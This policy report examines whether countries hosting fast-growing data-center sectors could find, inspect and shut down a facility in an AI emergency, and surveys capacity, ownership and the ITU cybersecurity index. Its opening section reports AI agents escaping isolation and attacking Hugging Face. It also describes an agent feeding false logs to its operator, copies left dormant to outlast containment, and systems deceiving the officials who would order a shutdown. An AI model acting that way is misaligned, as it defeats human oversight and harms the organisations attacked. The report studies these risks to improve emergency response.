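# Regulatory and incident-response capacity in countries with fast-growing data-center sectors

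## What stopping a data center in an emergency requires of a government

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the power supply, cooling and network connections they need. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for the British parliament, describes warehouse-like facilities on which almost all digital activity relies. Malaysia, Indonesia, Kenya and several Latin American countries host large data centers or are trying to attract the companies that build them, and foreign companies own or use most of these sites. The country where a data center stands, its host state, has legal authority over the land, the building and the people who work there. Even with that authority, a government may not know where the building is, who is using the machines inside, or how to shut them down.

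The industry measures data centers in megawatts of electrical power, rarely in floor area. The figure is the most power a site can draw, which limits how much equipment it can support. Britain's data centers total about 2,000 megawatts, according to Clark and colleagues. An AI chip is a processor, usually a GPU, that trains or runs AI models. If each chip draws two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a 40-megawatt building could run about 20,000 of them.

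In the example of the 40-megawatt building in an industrial park in southern Malaysia, the operator is the company that runs the building, its power and its cooling. It may not own any servers. It rents space and power to tenants, who install their own machines, an arrangement called co-location. One tenant might be a bank with a few racks. Another might be a cloud company, which fills a hall with AI chips and rents out computing over the internet. Whoever runs software on those chips is the end user, perhaps a startup in another country. The operator knows who leases the hall and how much electricity it draws, and the cloud company knows which account pays for which server, but quite possibly neither knows what the software is doing. The largest cloud companies also build and run their own data centers, where they are the operator as well.

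A regulator is a public body with legal power over a sector, such as electricity, telecommunications or cybersecurity. It typically acts through licenses, demands for information and orders. A computer security incident response team (CSIRT, also called a CERT or CIRT) takes in reports of attacks, warns the organizations at risk and helps them recover. It works mostly through cooperation, and whether it can compel anyone to act depends on national law.

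### Why a government might want to stop one

The most common reason to stop a data center in an emergency is a cyberattack. Attackers rent servers like other customers, and a government may need to stop an attack at the servers it comes from.

A stolen AI model is a less familiar case. A trained model is stored as files called weights. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading openly released models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a single cluster of only a few can run it. A thief who could never train such a model could therefore run one in a small rented space in the Malaysian building, and the site's power use would not reveal it.

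The third reason is an AI system acting outside its developer's control. Something close to this happened in July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Nobody had to shut down a data center, but if Hugging Face had needed a government to do so during those four days, it could not have said whose data center to shut down.

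Stopping a whole facility is an imprecise remedy. In most incidents, the developer could shut down the model or the cloud company could close the account, which would be faster and more targeted. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) think authorities would most want to cut a site's power in a middle range of cases, where a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware and no developer can switch off the software. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a co-location data center. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments. The license gives the original developer no control over the adapted agent or the hardware. The firm could act, but its monitoring shows nothing wrong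 because the agent has been feeding it false logs.

### Two plans for an AI emergency

Proposals for handling such a case are recent. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, mostly discuss how governments could halt AI development in an orderly way, but an appendix deals with emergency shutdown. Its two examples are a data center running a rogue autonomous AI and an AI that a malicious actor is using for a large cyberattack. The authors, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, list four groups of measures:

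- tracking down the hardware a rogue system is running on, for example through its IP address (its numerical address on the internet);
- slowing its spread, for example by making cloud companies, online banks and freelance-work platforms verify who their customers are;
- last-resort shutdown, which they consider fairly straightforward technically if the system is confined to data centers and perhaps impossible if it has spread to personal computers;
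- fail-safes in the stock market, the power grid and supply chains, so that a failure in one place does not cascade.

The paper also grades how ready the technology is for the halting measures in its main text, several of which a government would also need in an emergency. Tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centers both get the top grade, meaning they face no technological hurdle. Chips that report their own location get the lowest grade. So a government that cannot inspect a data center today probably lacks the laws, staff or political will to do so, rather than the technology.

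*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the usual steps of incident response (detection, verification, response, recovery) and splits the response in two. Containment comes first and halts the incident by denying the AI system the infrastructure it depends on, such as data centers, networks and power, though the system may survive in a confined state. Threat neutralization then removes the danger. It has to come before anyone relaxes the containment, because otherwise the situation returns to what it was before containment. A system working against its human controllers might have left dormant copies of itself on other devices, to be revived when the restrictions lift. Recovery, the repair of damage from both the incident and the response, comes last.

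A host state must be able to keep a data center shut down, possibly for weeks, while tenants press to have their servers back. It also needs someone competent to judge when the machines are safe to turn on again.

Gruetzemacher also grades containment by the disruption and harm it causes. Class 0 covers measures that disrupt at most a single facility. Class 1 includes shutting down computing clusters or whole cloud regions and disrupting networks. Class 2 is the emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power, which would do catastrophic harm to the public, and he reserves it for the most extreme threats. Shutting down the imagined building in Malaysia falls in Class 0, the easiest case. He expects few incidents to call for closing just two or three sites, since a system that has outgrown one data center has probably spread much further. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches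 before disaster strikes* (2026) similarly notes that the strongest AI systems run across many computers, with "no single plug to pull".

Both plans depend heavily on the government of the country where the servers are located. Barnett and his co-authors observe that authorities must know where AI hardware is in order to inspect it or shut it down, and they implicitly assume that each place has an authority able to do so. Gruetzemacher states this assumption explicitly, writing that Class 1 measures work only if the AI system depends on infrastructure that the authorities can access and control. He is concerned about a system that has hidden itself on consumer devices, but the condition also fails when the system is in one known building that the government has no right to enter. His framework does not cover detection or verification. He also acknowledges that no single nation could manage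 a major cross-border incident without either cooperating with other nations or violating their sovereignty, and he lists the lack of discussion of this problem among the framework's main limitations.

Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers, which makes it easier to track, and Barnett suggests in *The Closing Window* that pressure could deal with a few governments that refuse to take part. A willing government with no register of sites and no inspectors would leave much the same gap, and diplomatic pressure would do little to close it.

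### The chain of tasks

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an off switch works when people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. To meet those conditions, a host state has to do six things.

1. Find the site. The government needs an address, and an IP address may lead only to a cloud company's network.
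2. Identify the operator and the users. That means the tenant, the cloud company's customer and, if possible, the person behind the account.
3. Enter and examine. Officials need a legal right of entry, and people with them who can tell what a rack of servers is doing.
4. Receive a warning and pass it on. The alarm may come from a foreign company or government at night, and it has to get from whoever picks it up to somebody with the power to act.
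5. Order a stop. Some official must have the authority, and must know what evidence is enough to use it.
6. Carry it out. The operator can switch off the machines, or someone else can cut the electricity or the network connections.

An emergency may not follow that order. The warning may well come first, and an official with strong evidence might order a stop without sending anyone inside. Still, some of the tasks depend completely on others, and strength in one doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. An excellent CSIRT that receives a precise warning at night can do little if no official can lawfully act on it until a court opens. Similarly, a minister with broad emergency powers can do little without knowing where the data center is.

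If a government must meet all six requirements and has an 80% chance of meeting each in time, independently of the others, it would succeed about 26% of the time. The 80% is invented, and independence is probably too optimistic an assumption when the opponent is a capable AI system. Colgan and colleagues point out that such a system could cause several failures at once by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown or by compromising the computers that would transmit the order.

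A gap early in the chain also makes the later steps more disruptive. If officials can trace an attack to one customer of one cloud company, they can ask the company to close that account. If they know only which building it comes from, they would have to shut down the whole building, cutting off other customers such as a bank. Few officials would order that quickly on weak evidence, and they may be right not to, since a mistaken shutdown does real damage.

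Rich countries have these problems too. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully and swiftly cut the power to an AI system that had escaped control. They describe six escalating responses, from monitoring by the developer to disconnection from the grid, and explain why each might fail. An operator may be unwilling to act or unreachable. Blocking every network path requires reaching many private companies, and the block can fail if one path is missed. Grid disconnection can fail if the data center has backup power or if the AI agent has access to computing outside US jurisdiction. If that computing is in Malaysia or Kenya, that country's government would have to act next, and it would have its own series of tasks to complete.

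### The lack of a precedent

As of early December 2026, no host state is known to have stopped a data center because of an AI emergency. The closest events of the year were actions by a private company and by the US government. Hugging Face defended its own network, and on June 12 the US government issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and full access returned only on July 1. Perez notes that neither action relied on a law written for AI. The Anthropic case shows that a government can get results quickly when it has leverage over the developer, but most host states lack that leverage because the developer is in another country. The evidence can also be disputed, as when Anthropic argued that the flaw behind the directive was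 narrow and already known.

Perez also used two language models to code incidents from a public AI incident database for whether anyone stopped the system. Nobody did in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained. For harms such as deepfakes and fraud, the missing element was mostly the legal authority to intervene, while for physical harms and autonomous agents it was mostly the technical capacity. Few of these incidents resemble an emergency at a data center, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of how a host state would perform, but the distinction between missing authority and missing capacity still applies. Seven of the 40 AI governance instruments he surveyed in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam contain binding requirements on stopping a system.

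New legislation has moved slowly. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep a means of shutting them down and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order its use (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). Because the bill applies to developers, it would help a host state only if the developer still controlled the system. In Britain, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed an amendment that included shutting down data centers themselves in the face of a national security threat (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

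In September the British government rejected a proposed "kill switch" for dangerous AI. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), it reasoned that blocking dangerous models at home would do little if they remained available or if others developed them elsewhere. In October ministers put forward their own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in the critical commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. The objection that dangerous models could still be available or developed elsewhere is fair for Britain, but it is weaker for a country that hosts the servers, because a shutdown there would affect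 the hardware itself.

There is no direct precedent, so the evidence on host states has to come from related events: investigations into smuggled AI chips, ordinary cyberattacks and how national teams handled them, power failures, and cases where regulators used their powers against data centers or networks for other reasons.

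## Where data centers are growing fastest, and who owns them

The Asia-Pacific data-center pipeline, meaning sites under construction or planned, reached a record 26.5 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, according to the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield (Foo, 2026, *Asia Pacific's Data Centre Development Pipeline Reaches Record 26.5GW in H1 2026*). Only 4.8 gigawatts of that was under construction, and about 1.4 gigawatts opened in the same six months. Headlines tend to use the pipeline figure, but officials can inspect or shut down only data centers that are already operating, so each country's operating capacity and pipeline should be reported separately.

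### Johor and the rest of Malaysia

Live data-center capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, grew from 94 megawatts in 2023 to 1,110 megawatts by mid-2026, according to Cushman & Wakefield figures reported in *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026). Another 602 megawatts were under construction and 2,486 were planned. Tenants take new space almost as soon as it opens, leaving only 0.7% of co-location capacity vacant.

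Much of this demand spilled over from Singapore, which paused approvals of large data centers from 2019 to 2022. Johor offered nearby land and cheap power. Industrial electricity cost $0.06 to $0.09 per kilowatt-hour in Malaysia in 2025, against $0.21 to $0.24 in Singapore, according to Stan's *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031* (2026). The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), a regional body that monitors economies, adds a political reason. Its *Annual Consultation Report Malaysia 2026* (2026) describes the country as a neutral destination for investors from the United States and China.

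The Klang Valley, around Kuala Lumpur, is the older cluster. In 2024 it had 37 of Malaysia's 54 data centers but only 107 megawatts of capacity, while Johor had most of the country's capacity, 397 megawatts, at 12 sites, according to figures AMRO compiled from the consultancy Knight Frank. A stolen AI model could run in one of the small data centers outside Johor as easily as on a Johor campus.

The property firm JLL counted about 1,025 megawatts of live data-center capacity in Malaysia at the end of 2025 and forecast roughly 2,100 by the end of 2026, according to NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026*. AMRO estimates 860 to 1,000 megawatts for the end of 2025 and projects 3,000 to 4,000 by 2029.

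### Why the counts for Johor differ so widely

Published totals for data-center capacity in Johor range from about 1.1 to 7 gigawatts. The low figure is live capacity. The best-known high figure is Knight Frank's total of 5.8 gigawatts for the second quarter of 2025, which includes 2 gigawatts of newly announced projects (The Star, *Low data centre vacancy in Johor even as capacity doubles*, 2025).

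Announcements also account for much of the gap between consultancies' estimates. JLL put Johor's pipeline at 2,570 megawatts for the same half-year, according to w.media's *Johor & Kuala Lumpur to emerge as Southeast Asia’s biggest data center market* (2025). Cushman & Wakefield's growth rates imply that Johor had no more than about 900 megawatts live at the time. Subtracting that from Knight Frank's total leaves a pipeline of at least 4,900 megawatts, nearly twice JLL's figure. Without the 2 gigawatts of new announcements, Knight Frank's pipeline would be about 2,900 megawatts, roughly in line with JLL's.

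Estimates of capacity under construction also depend on the definition used. Cushman & Wakefield includes a project only once work has begun on the site and the developer has announced an opening date. By that definition, Johor had 315 megawatts under construction at the end of 2025. JLL's figure from early 2026 was 1,500 megawatts, perhaps because it counts a whole campus once the first building goes up. Planned capacity is defined even more loosely. Of the roughly 4 gigawatts that the research firm Arizton listed as upcoming in Johor in November 2025, 3.3 gigawatts had land and power but had not broken ground, Stan writes. Arizton also forecasts that Malaysia will reach 679 megawatts by 2031, which is less than Cushman & Wakefield already counts as live in Johor, so the two firms must be measuring different things.

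The 7-gigawatt figure is the most doubtful. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes it to JLL and applies it to Johor alone. But JLL's national figures from earlier in the year (live, under construction and planned) add up to about 7.1 gigawatts for all of Malaysia. Either Johor's pipeline grew extremely fast or someone mistakenly applied the national total to Johor.

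TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* attributes the figures of 1,110 megawatts and 0.7% vacancy to Knight Frank, while Yaacob attributes the same figures to Cushman & Wakefield. Two separate surveys would be unlikely to match on both figures, so these sources are probably repeating one count and don't confirm each other.

Johor's data-center capacity in mid-2026, about 1.1 gigawatts, is the right figure for judging the government's ability to respond. The 602 megawatts under construction are a fair guide to how much the government's workload will grow soon. The remaining planned capacity may never be built.

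### Who owns and uses the Malaysian sites

Foreign companies dominate at each level, though in different roles. AirTrunk, an Australian company, and Bridge Data Centres, backed by the US investment firm Bain Capital, have the most live capacity among co-location operators across Singapore, Johor and Indonesia's Riau Islands, according to w.media's *Johor still dominates growth story in SIJORI*. DayOne, a Singapore-based developer, is expanding fast with borrowed money. In October 2026 seven banks lent it another 15 billion ringgit ($3.67 billion), doubling its Johor financing to 30 billion ringgit (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*).

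DayOne's campus at Nusajaya in Johor has grown quickly. Land clearing began in June 2023, according to the research group Epoch AI. Two buildings with 50 megawatts were running by the end of 2024, and six with 240 megawatts by January 2026. Epoch AI now puts the campus at 473 megawatts, equal to about two-fifths of the live capacity Cushman & Wakefield counted in all of Johor. It estimates that the site holds computing power equivalent to 584,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at a cost of $17.9 billion. If a regulator had started setting up an inspection regime when land clearing began and taken three years to finish, the campus would already have been one of the larger AI sites in Asia by the time the regime was ready.

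The tenants and cloud companies are a mix of American, Chinese and Southeast Asian firms. The market-data firm DC Byte describes Johor as a build-to-suit market, in which a developer builds for one known customer, and names ByteDance (the Chinese parent of TikTok) and Sea Group of Singapore as customers. Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba have all invested in the state, AsiaOne reports. Alibaba has opened a cloud region (a group of data centers from which it sells computing) in Johor. Microsoft opened one near Kuala Lumpur in May 2025 and plans another in Johor Bahru, the state capital. These companies rent out general-purpose computing as well as AI chips, so readers can infer little from their names about what runs on the machines.

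Malaysian companies are also building data centers. The conglomerate YTL, one of Nvidia's cloud partners, is building a 500-megawatt campus at Kulai, according to TechNave's *Malaysia to double its data centre capacity by the end of 2026*. Some land buyers are numbered local subsidiaries. Cushman & Wakefield's list of sales in Johor in the second quarter of 2026 includes a 65-acre site bought by DayOne Data Centers Malaysia III and a 50-acre site bought by KNBDC Malaysia Five. An official who looked up either plot would still have to work out who controls the subsidiary and who rents from it.

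Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that people in the industry estimate about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-center capacity serves China. That would be around 700 megawatts. The 1.4-gigawatt total is plausible, since it lies between JLL's counts for the end of 2025 and its forecast for the end of 2026. The estimate of China's share is little better than hearsay, because Teoh doesn't name the sources or give a method. "Serves the Chinese market" might mean that a Chinese company rents the servers, that the users are in China, or that a Chinese app runs there for users in Indonesia. Operators don't have to tell the government who their end users are, so there is no official figure to check the estimate against.

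Nvidia requires its cloud partners to collect some information about customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. That cap is suspiciously close to the estimate of "about half", but it applies only to Nvidia's partners and limits each company's sales rather than a country's data-center capacity. The estimate is decent evidence that Chinese demand is large, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish a 50% share from 30% or 70%.

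### Jakarta and Batam

Indonesia's sector is a little under a third the size of Malaysia's. Live capacity rose from 278 to 321 megawatts during 2025, with another 186 megawatts under construction and 901 planned, according to Cushman & Wakefield figures reported by the regional news site APSN (2026). This capacity was spread over 58 data centers and 31 operators. The consultancy KPMG (2026) finds that Greater Jakarta has 67.7% of the combined capacity of Jakarta, Batam and East Java, counting sites under construction. Jakarta has plenty of spare capacity, with a vacancy rate of 20.5% in the figures TechRepublic cites.

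Batam is an island a short ferry ride from Singapore, and its appeal resembles Johor's. Oracle, the American cloud company, already owns an operating AI data center there. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) estimates its size at 72 megawatts and its computing power at the equivalent of 84,000 H100 chips. Firmus Technologies plans to build a 360-megawatt site with Nvidia chips on the island, according to TechRepublic. TechNode Global reports that the research firm BMI puts Batam's whole pipeline at over 400 megawatts. If both figures are right, the Firmus project makes up most of that pipeline.

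BMI estimates that Indonesian operators held only about 10% of the country's live capacity in early 2026. The other operators are mostly international companies backed by private equity. KPMG lists Digital Edge with 40 megawatts at two sites and the American operator Equinix with 32 megawatts at one. DAMAC, a developer from Dubai, has announced a $2.3 billion AI data center in Jakarta, according to Business Wire (2026). Indonesia's sovereign wealth fund, the Indonesia Investment Authority, is also developing a campus in Batam with DayOne.

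### Kenya and the Olkaria project

Kenya has more data-center capacity planned or under construction than in operation. Xalam Analytics' *Kenya Data Center Market Briefing* (2025) estimates that the country had 13 megawatts live in 2024, with 30 under construction and about 50 more in the long-term pipeline. Live capacity has grown since. The Baxtel directory's *Kenya Data Center Market* lists 11 megawatts for the American company Digital Realty and 7 for Safaricom, Kenya's largest telecom operator. With 2.5 megawatts at iXAfrica's Nairobi site, these three companies alone have roughly 20 megawatts, though the whole country's capacity is still no more than that of one building at Nusajaya.

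The new sites mostly serve local and regional business. Digital Realty's second Nairobi data center opened in September 2026 with 6.2 megawatts, according to w.media's *Digital Realty expands Kenyan campus with 6.2 MW data center* (2026), and is intended for banks, internet providers and cloud companies. Knight Frank's *Kenya Market Update H2 2025* reports that iXAfrica has financing to grow to 22.5 megawatts. The largest project under construction is a 44-megawatt site at Tatu City, a special economic zone near Nairobi, where Airtel Africa's subsidiary Nxtra broke ground in September 2025. *Nxtra Nairobi*, an entry in the public directory Data Center Map, gives early 2027 as the expected date for full operation but no address within the zone, though Kenyan officials presumably have one.

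Kenya's most famous data center project is a planned $1 billion site at Olkaria in the Rift Valley, to be powered by geothermal energy. Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 announced it in May 2024, during President William Ruto's visit to Washington. The first phase was to provide 100 megawatts for Microsoft's Azure cloud by 2026, with a long-term goal of 1 gigawatt. Construction had not started by May 2026, and in *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026), Semafor judged the project unlikely to go ahead.

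Ruto blamed electricity, saying that Kenya would have to switch off half the country to run the site. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) instead reports, citing unnamed sources, that the companies wanted the government to commit to paying for a certain amount of computing capacity each year, and that talks broke down when the government couldn't guarantee as much as Microsoft had asked. Officials also told Semafor that the National Treasury never approved the funding.

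The payment dispute explains the project's failure to start better than Kenya's limited power supply does. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's massive Kenya AI data center*, Kenya has 3,000 to 3,200 megawatts of generating capacity and a record peak demand of 2,444 megawatts. The full gigawatt would overwhelm that system, but the first phase was 100 megawatts, about 4% of peak demand.

John Tanui, Kenya's senior civil servant for digital policy, said in May that talks on the Microsoft-G42 data center at Olkaria were continuing, and The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* reports that nobody has formally cancelled the project. In September, Whitehead (2026) still described it as Microsoft's most stalled project in Africa in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*. Olkaria should therefore be classed as neither live nor under construction.

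Whitehead (2026) reports in *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa* that the Greek company Amaco Energy Group proposed a $1.5 billion AI data center that would draw no power from the national grid. If the project goes ahead, the national power company could not cut the data center's electricity in an emergency.

### Latin America

The Latin American projects below are described as companies and governments had announced them by the end of 2025, and several may have changed since. Brazil has the region's largest market, centered on São Paulo, where Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run cloud regions. Newer plans are farther from the big cities. In December 2025 TikTok committed more than 200 billion reais (roughly $37 billion) to a data center in an export zone near the port of Pecém, in the northeastern state of Ceará. The Brazilian company Omnia is the developer and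 TikTok is the tenant. In southern Brazil, the operator Scala, which the US investment firm DigitalBridge controls, has proposed an "AI City" of up to 4,750 megawatts, but the initial commitment is for a first stage of 54 megawatts.

The state of Querétaro has become Mexico's main data-center cluster. Microsoft opened a cloud region there in May 2024, Google in December 2024 and Amazon in January 2025. Amazon said it would spend $5 billion over 15 years. The three companies use these regions to sell computing to customers including Mexican banks, retailers and public bodies, so shutting one down could disrupt services far outside the state.

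Chile has hosted a Google data center at Quilicura, near Santiago, since 2015, and Microsoft opened a cloud region there in 2025. Google's second site, at Cerrillos, met long opposition over its water use. In 2024 an environmental court partly reversed its permit, and Google said it would restart the approval process with an air-cooled design.

Uruguay, Paraguay and Argentina are smaller or newer markets at very different stages. Google began building an $850 million data center in Canelones, Uruguay, in 2024. Paraguay has cheap surplus hydropower from the Itaipú dam, which has so far attracted mostly cryptocurrency miners. In Argentina, OpenAI and a local company, Sur Energy, signed a letter of intent in October 2025 for a site of up to 500 megawatts and $25 billion. As Kenya's experience shows, a letter of intent does not commit the signatories to build.

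### Who approves projects, and what they gain

Governments want data centers for the investment they bring. Data centers accounted for 95.8 billion ringgit, or 43.9%, of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, according to Teoh. In 2021 the figure was 1.25 billion ringgit, or 0.4%. Approved money may not have been spent yet, however. By November 2026, bankers were telling Teoh that about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian projects had stalled until the terms of new US chip controls were known.

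Malaysia's lasting gain from data centers is smaller than the approvals suggest. AMRO estimates that the country keeps only about 30% of the value added from building a data center, mostly through construction work, because the servers, cooling and power equipment are largely imported. Once the site is running, about 70% of operating expenses are domestic, mainly leases and utility bills. A typical site has only 30 to 50 permanent jobs.

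Malaysia still offers generous tax incentives. Under its main scheme, a new digital infrastructure company can choose either a special tax rate of 10% or 15% or an allowance worth 60% or 100% of its capital spending. The level depends on conditions such as the number of full-time local staff. Two federal agencies, the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) and the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation (MDEC), promote the country and help foreign operators enter the market. The federal government issued planning guidelines in 2024, mainly for sites above 1 megawatt, and an overarching framework for approvals in July 2025.

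Malaysia's constitution gives states control over land, so they can refuse a project that federal agencies want. Johor turned down about 30% of applications between June and October 2024, largely because operators couldn't show that they would use resources sustainably. Late in 2025 it banned two categories of data center that can require up to 50 million liters of water a day. Selangor, the state around Kuala Lumpur, bans no category outright but requires 30% local content in areas such as cooling systems and chip design.

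Residents have pushed the states in this direction. In February 2026 people in southern Johor protested against a data center complex, the first protests of their kind in Malaysia. In April the opposition Socialist Party criticized a 1.75 billion ringgit project in Selangor for putting corporations before communities, AsiaOne reports. The pressure is likely to grow along with power demand. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects data centers to take about 40% of Johor's electricity by 2035, according to *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands* (Hsiao, 2026). In Ceará, members of the Anacé Indigenous people have objected to the TikTok project, partly over water. These disputes are about water, electricity and land, and nobody appears to have protested over who the tenants are.

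Elsewhere, approval is divided among more authorities. Investors in Indonesia have to go through several agencies because no single office handles approvals, AMRO writes, and Batam has its own free-trade-zone authority. Kenya offers a ten-year corporate tax holiday in some export zones and requires an environmental assessment before it licenses a data center. In Querétaro, the state government tries to attract data-center companies, while federal bodies control electricity and water.

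| Country | Live capacity | Pipeline | Main foreign companies | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | About 1,025 MW (end of 2025); Johor alone 1,110 MW (mid-2026) | 1,039 MW under construction nationally; 2,486 MW planned in Johor (mid-2026) | DayOne, AirTrunk, Bridge, Microsoft, ByteDance, Alibaba | States for land; federal agencies for investment and tax incentives |
| Indonesia | 321 MW (end of 2025) | 186 MW under construction, 901 MW planned (end of 2025) | Oracle, DayOne, Digital Edge, Equinix | Several agencies; a separate zone authority in Batam |
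| Kenya | 13 MW (2024); roughly 20 MW by late 2026 | 44 MW under construction at Tatu City; Olkaria stalled | Digital Realty, Airtel's Nxtra | Environmental assessment before licensing; Treasury if public money is needed |
| Brazil | Cloud regions around São Paulo | TikTok site in Ceará; Scala's "AI City" | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, TikTok | State environmental agencies; a federal council for export zones |
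| Chile | Google site and Microsoft cloud region | Google's Cerrillos site, back in planning | Google, Microsoft | National environmental assessment service |
| Mexico (Querétaro) | Three cloud regions, opened 2024–25 | Amazon's $5 billion over 15 years | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | State government; federal power and water bodies |
| Uruguay | No large AI site | Google site under construction | Google | Environment ministry |
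| Argentina | No large AI site | Up to 500 MW, letter of intent only | OpenAI | Economy ministry for large-investment incentives |

### Can an agency that attracts investors also supervise them?

Bodies set up to attract investment may be poor at policing it. An agency judged by the value of the investment it approves has little reason to scrutinize investors, and closing a site would deter others. The conflict is greater in Indonesia, where the sovereign wealth fund is helping to build the Batam campus and would lose money if the government shut it down. In Malaysia, the trade and industry ministry oversees MIDA and also responded for the government when Speedmatrix, a data center tenant, faced allegations of chip smuggling.

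The record is more mixed than that argument predicts. Johor has tried harder than almost anywhere to attract data centers, yet it rejected nearly a third of applications over several months. Kenya's Treasury withheld approval from a project the president had announced in Washington. Approving bodies also hold information that a police force or a CSIRT would otherwise have to gather. MIDA has mapped operational, under-construction and planned data centers across Malaysia, according to EdgeProp's *Malaysia’s data-centre footprint expands as cloud and AI investments deepen across Asean* (2025). That map would give officials a starting point for finding a site.

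But Johor's refusals came before construction and concerned resources, an issue residents and utilities were already raising, while Kenya's concerned money. Neither shows that an approving body would check what tenants do with the servers years later, when the building is full and the planning permission is no longer at stake. Approving bodies have a conflict of interest, but their narrower mandate may matter more, because a body that has never had to ask about end users won't have that information during an incident.

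Tax incentives could extend a government's leverage after a data center opens, because a company that breaks the conditions can lose the benefit. Brazil tried something similar in September 2025 with a provisional measure that offered tax relief on data center equipment to companies that reserved at least 10% of their computing for the domestic market. Provisional measures lapse unless Congress makes them permanent. The measure was intended as industrial policy, not security, but to enforce the condition, the government would have to learn at least roughly who was using the machines. Malaysia's conditions on capital spending and local staff don't give its government that reason to find out.

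## What the Global Cybersecurity Index measures

Malaysia, Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil are all in the top tier of the Global Cybersecurity Index (GCI), together with the United States, Britain and Singapore. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, publishes the index, which scores 194 countries from 0 to 100. ITU's questions barely touch on the powers that an emergency at a data center would require, so a place in the top tier does not show that these four host states are well prepared for one.

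### How ITU calculates the score

ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024) is the fifth edition since 2015. It sorts a country's cybersecurity measures into five groups, which ITU calls pillars:

- legal measures, such as laws on cybercrime, data protection and critical infrastructure;
- technical measures, mainly incident-response teams (CSIRTs) and security standards;
- organizational measures, such as a national strategy and an agency responsible for it;
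- capacity development, which includes training, school curricula, awareness campaigns and research;
- cooperation with other countries, with companies and between government agencies.

ITU put 83 questions to each government and scored all except the one on training for small businesses. An official in each country, the focal point, gathered the answers and supporting documents. A "yes" earns 1 point, a measure that is partial or in progress earns 0.5, and a "no" earns 0. According to ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024 Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), one relevant document, web link, video or photo is enough for full marks on a question. If neither the country nor ITU finds any evidence, the recommended mark is 0. Governments returned 152 questionnaires. For the other 42 countries, ITU staff researched the answers and sent them to each government for comment.

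The questions carry different weights. To set them, ITU asked 140 experts to divide a budget of points among the questions in their field, then averaged the results. About 90% of the experts came from governments or regulators, the kind of institution that ITU was grading. ITU withheld the weights from countries during data collection so that they would not influence the answers.

Each pillar is worth 20 points. If the weights within a pillar add up to 1, the formula is:

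pillar score = 20 × (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ)

Here q is the mark on each question (1, 0.5 or 0), w is that question's weight, and n is the number of questions in the pillar. The total is the sum of the five pillar scores, so a country can make up for a weak pillar with strong ones, as ITU acknowledges.

### What the questions cover

None of the 83 questions in ITU's *Indice mondial de cybersécurité*, the French version of the questionnaire, is about locating, entering or stopping a private facility. The table pairs each of a host state's six tasks in an emergency with the closest question.

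| Task | Nearest question | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Find the site | Does a regulation deal with identifying and protecting critical information infrastructure? | Whether the data center counts as critical |
| Identify the operator and users | None | |
| Enter and examine | Does a regulation require cybersecurity audits of central government, ministries or their contractors? | Any site without a government contract |
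| Receive a warning and pass it on | Is there a fully operational national or government CSIRT? | Whether it serves private companies, and whether anyone answers at night |
| Order a stop | None | |
| Carry it out | Does the CSIRT hold regular drills? | Whether any drill includes a shutdown |

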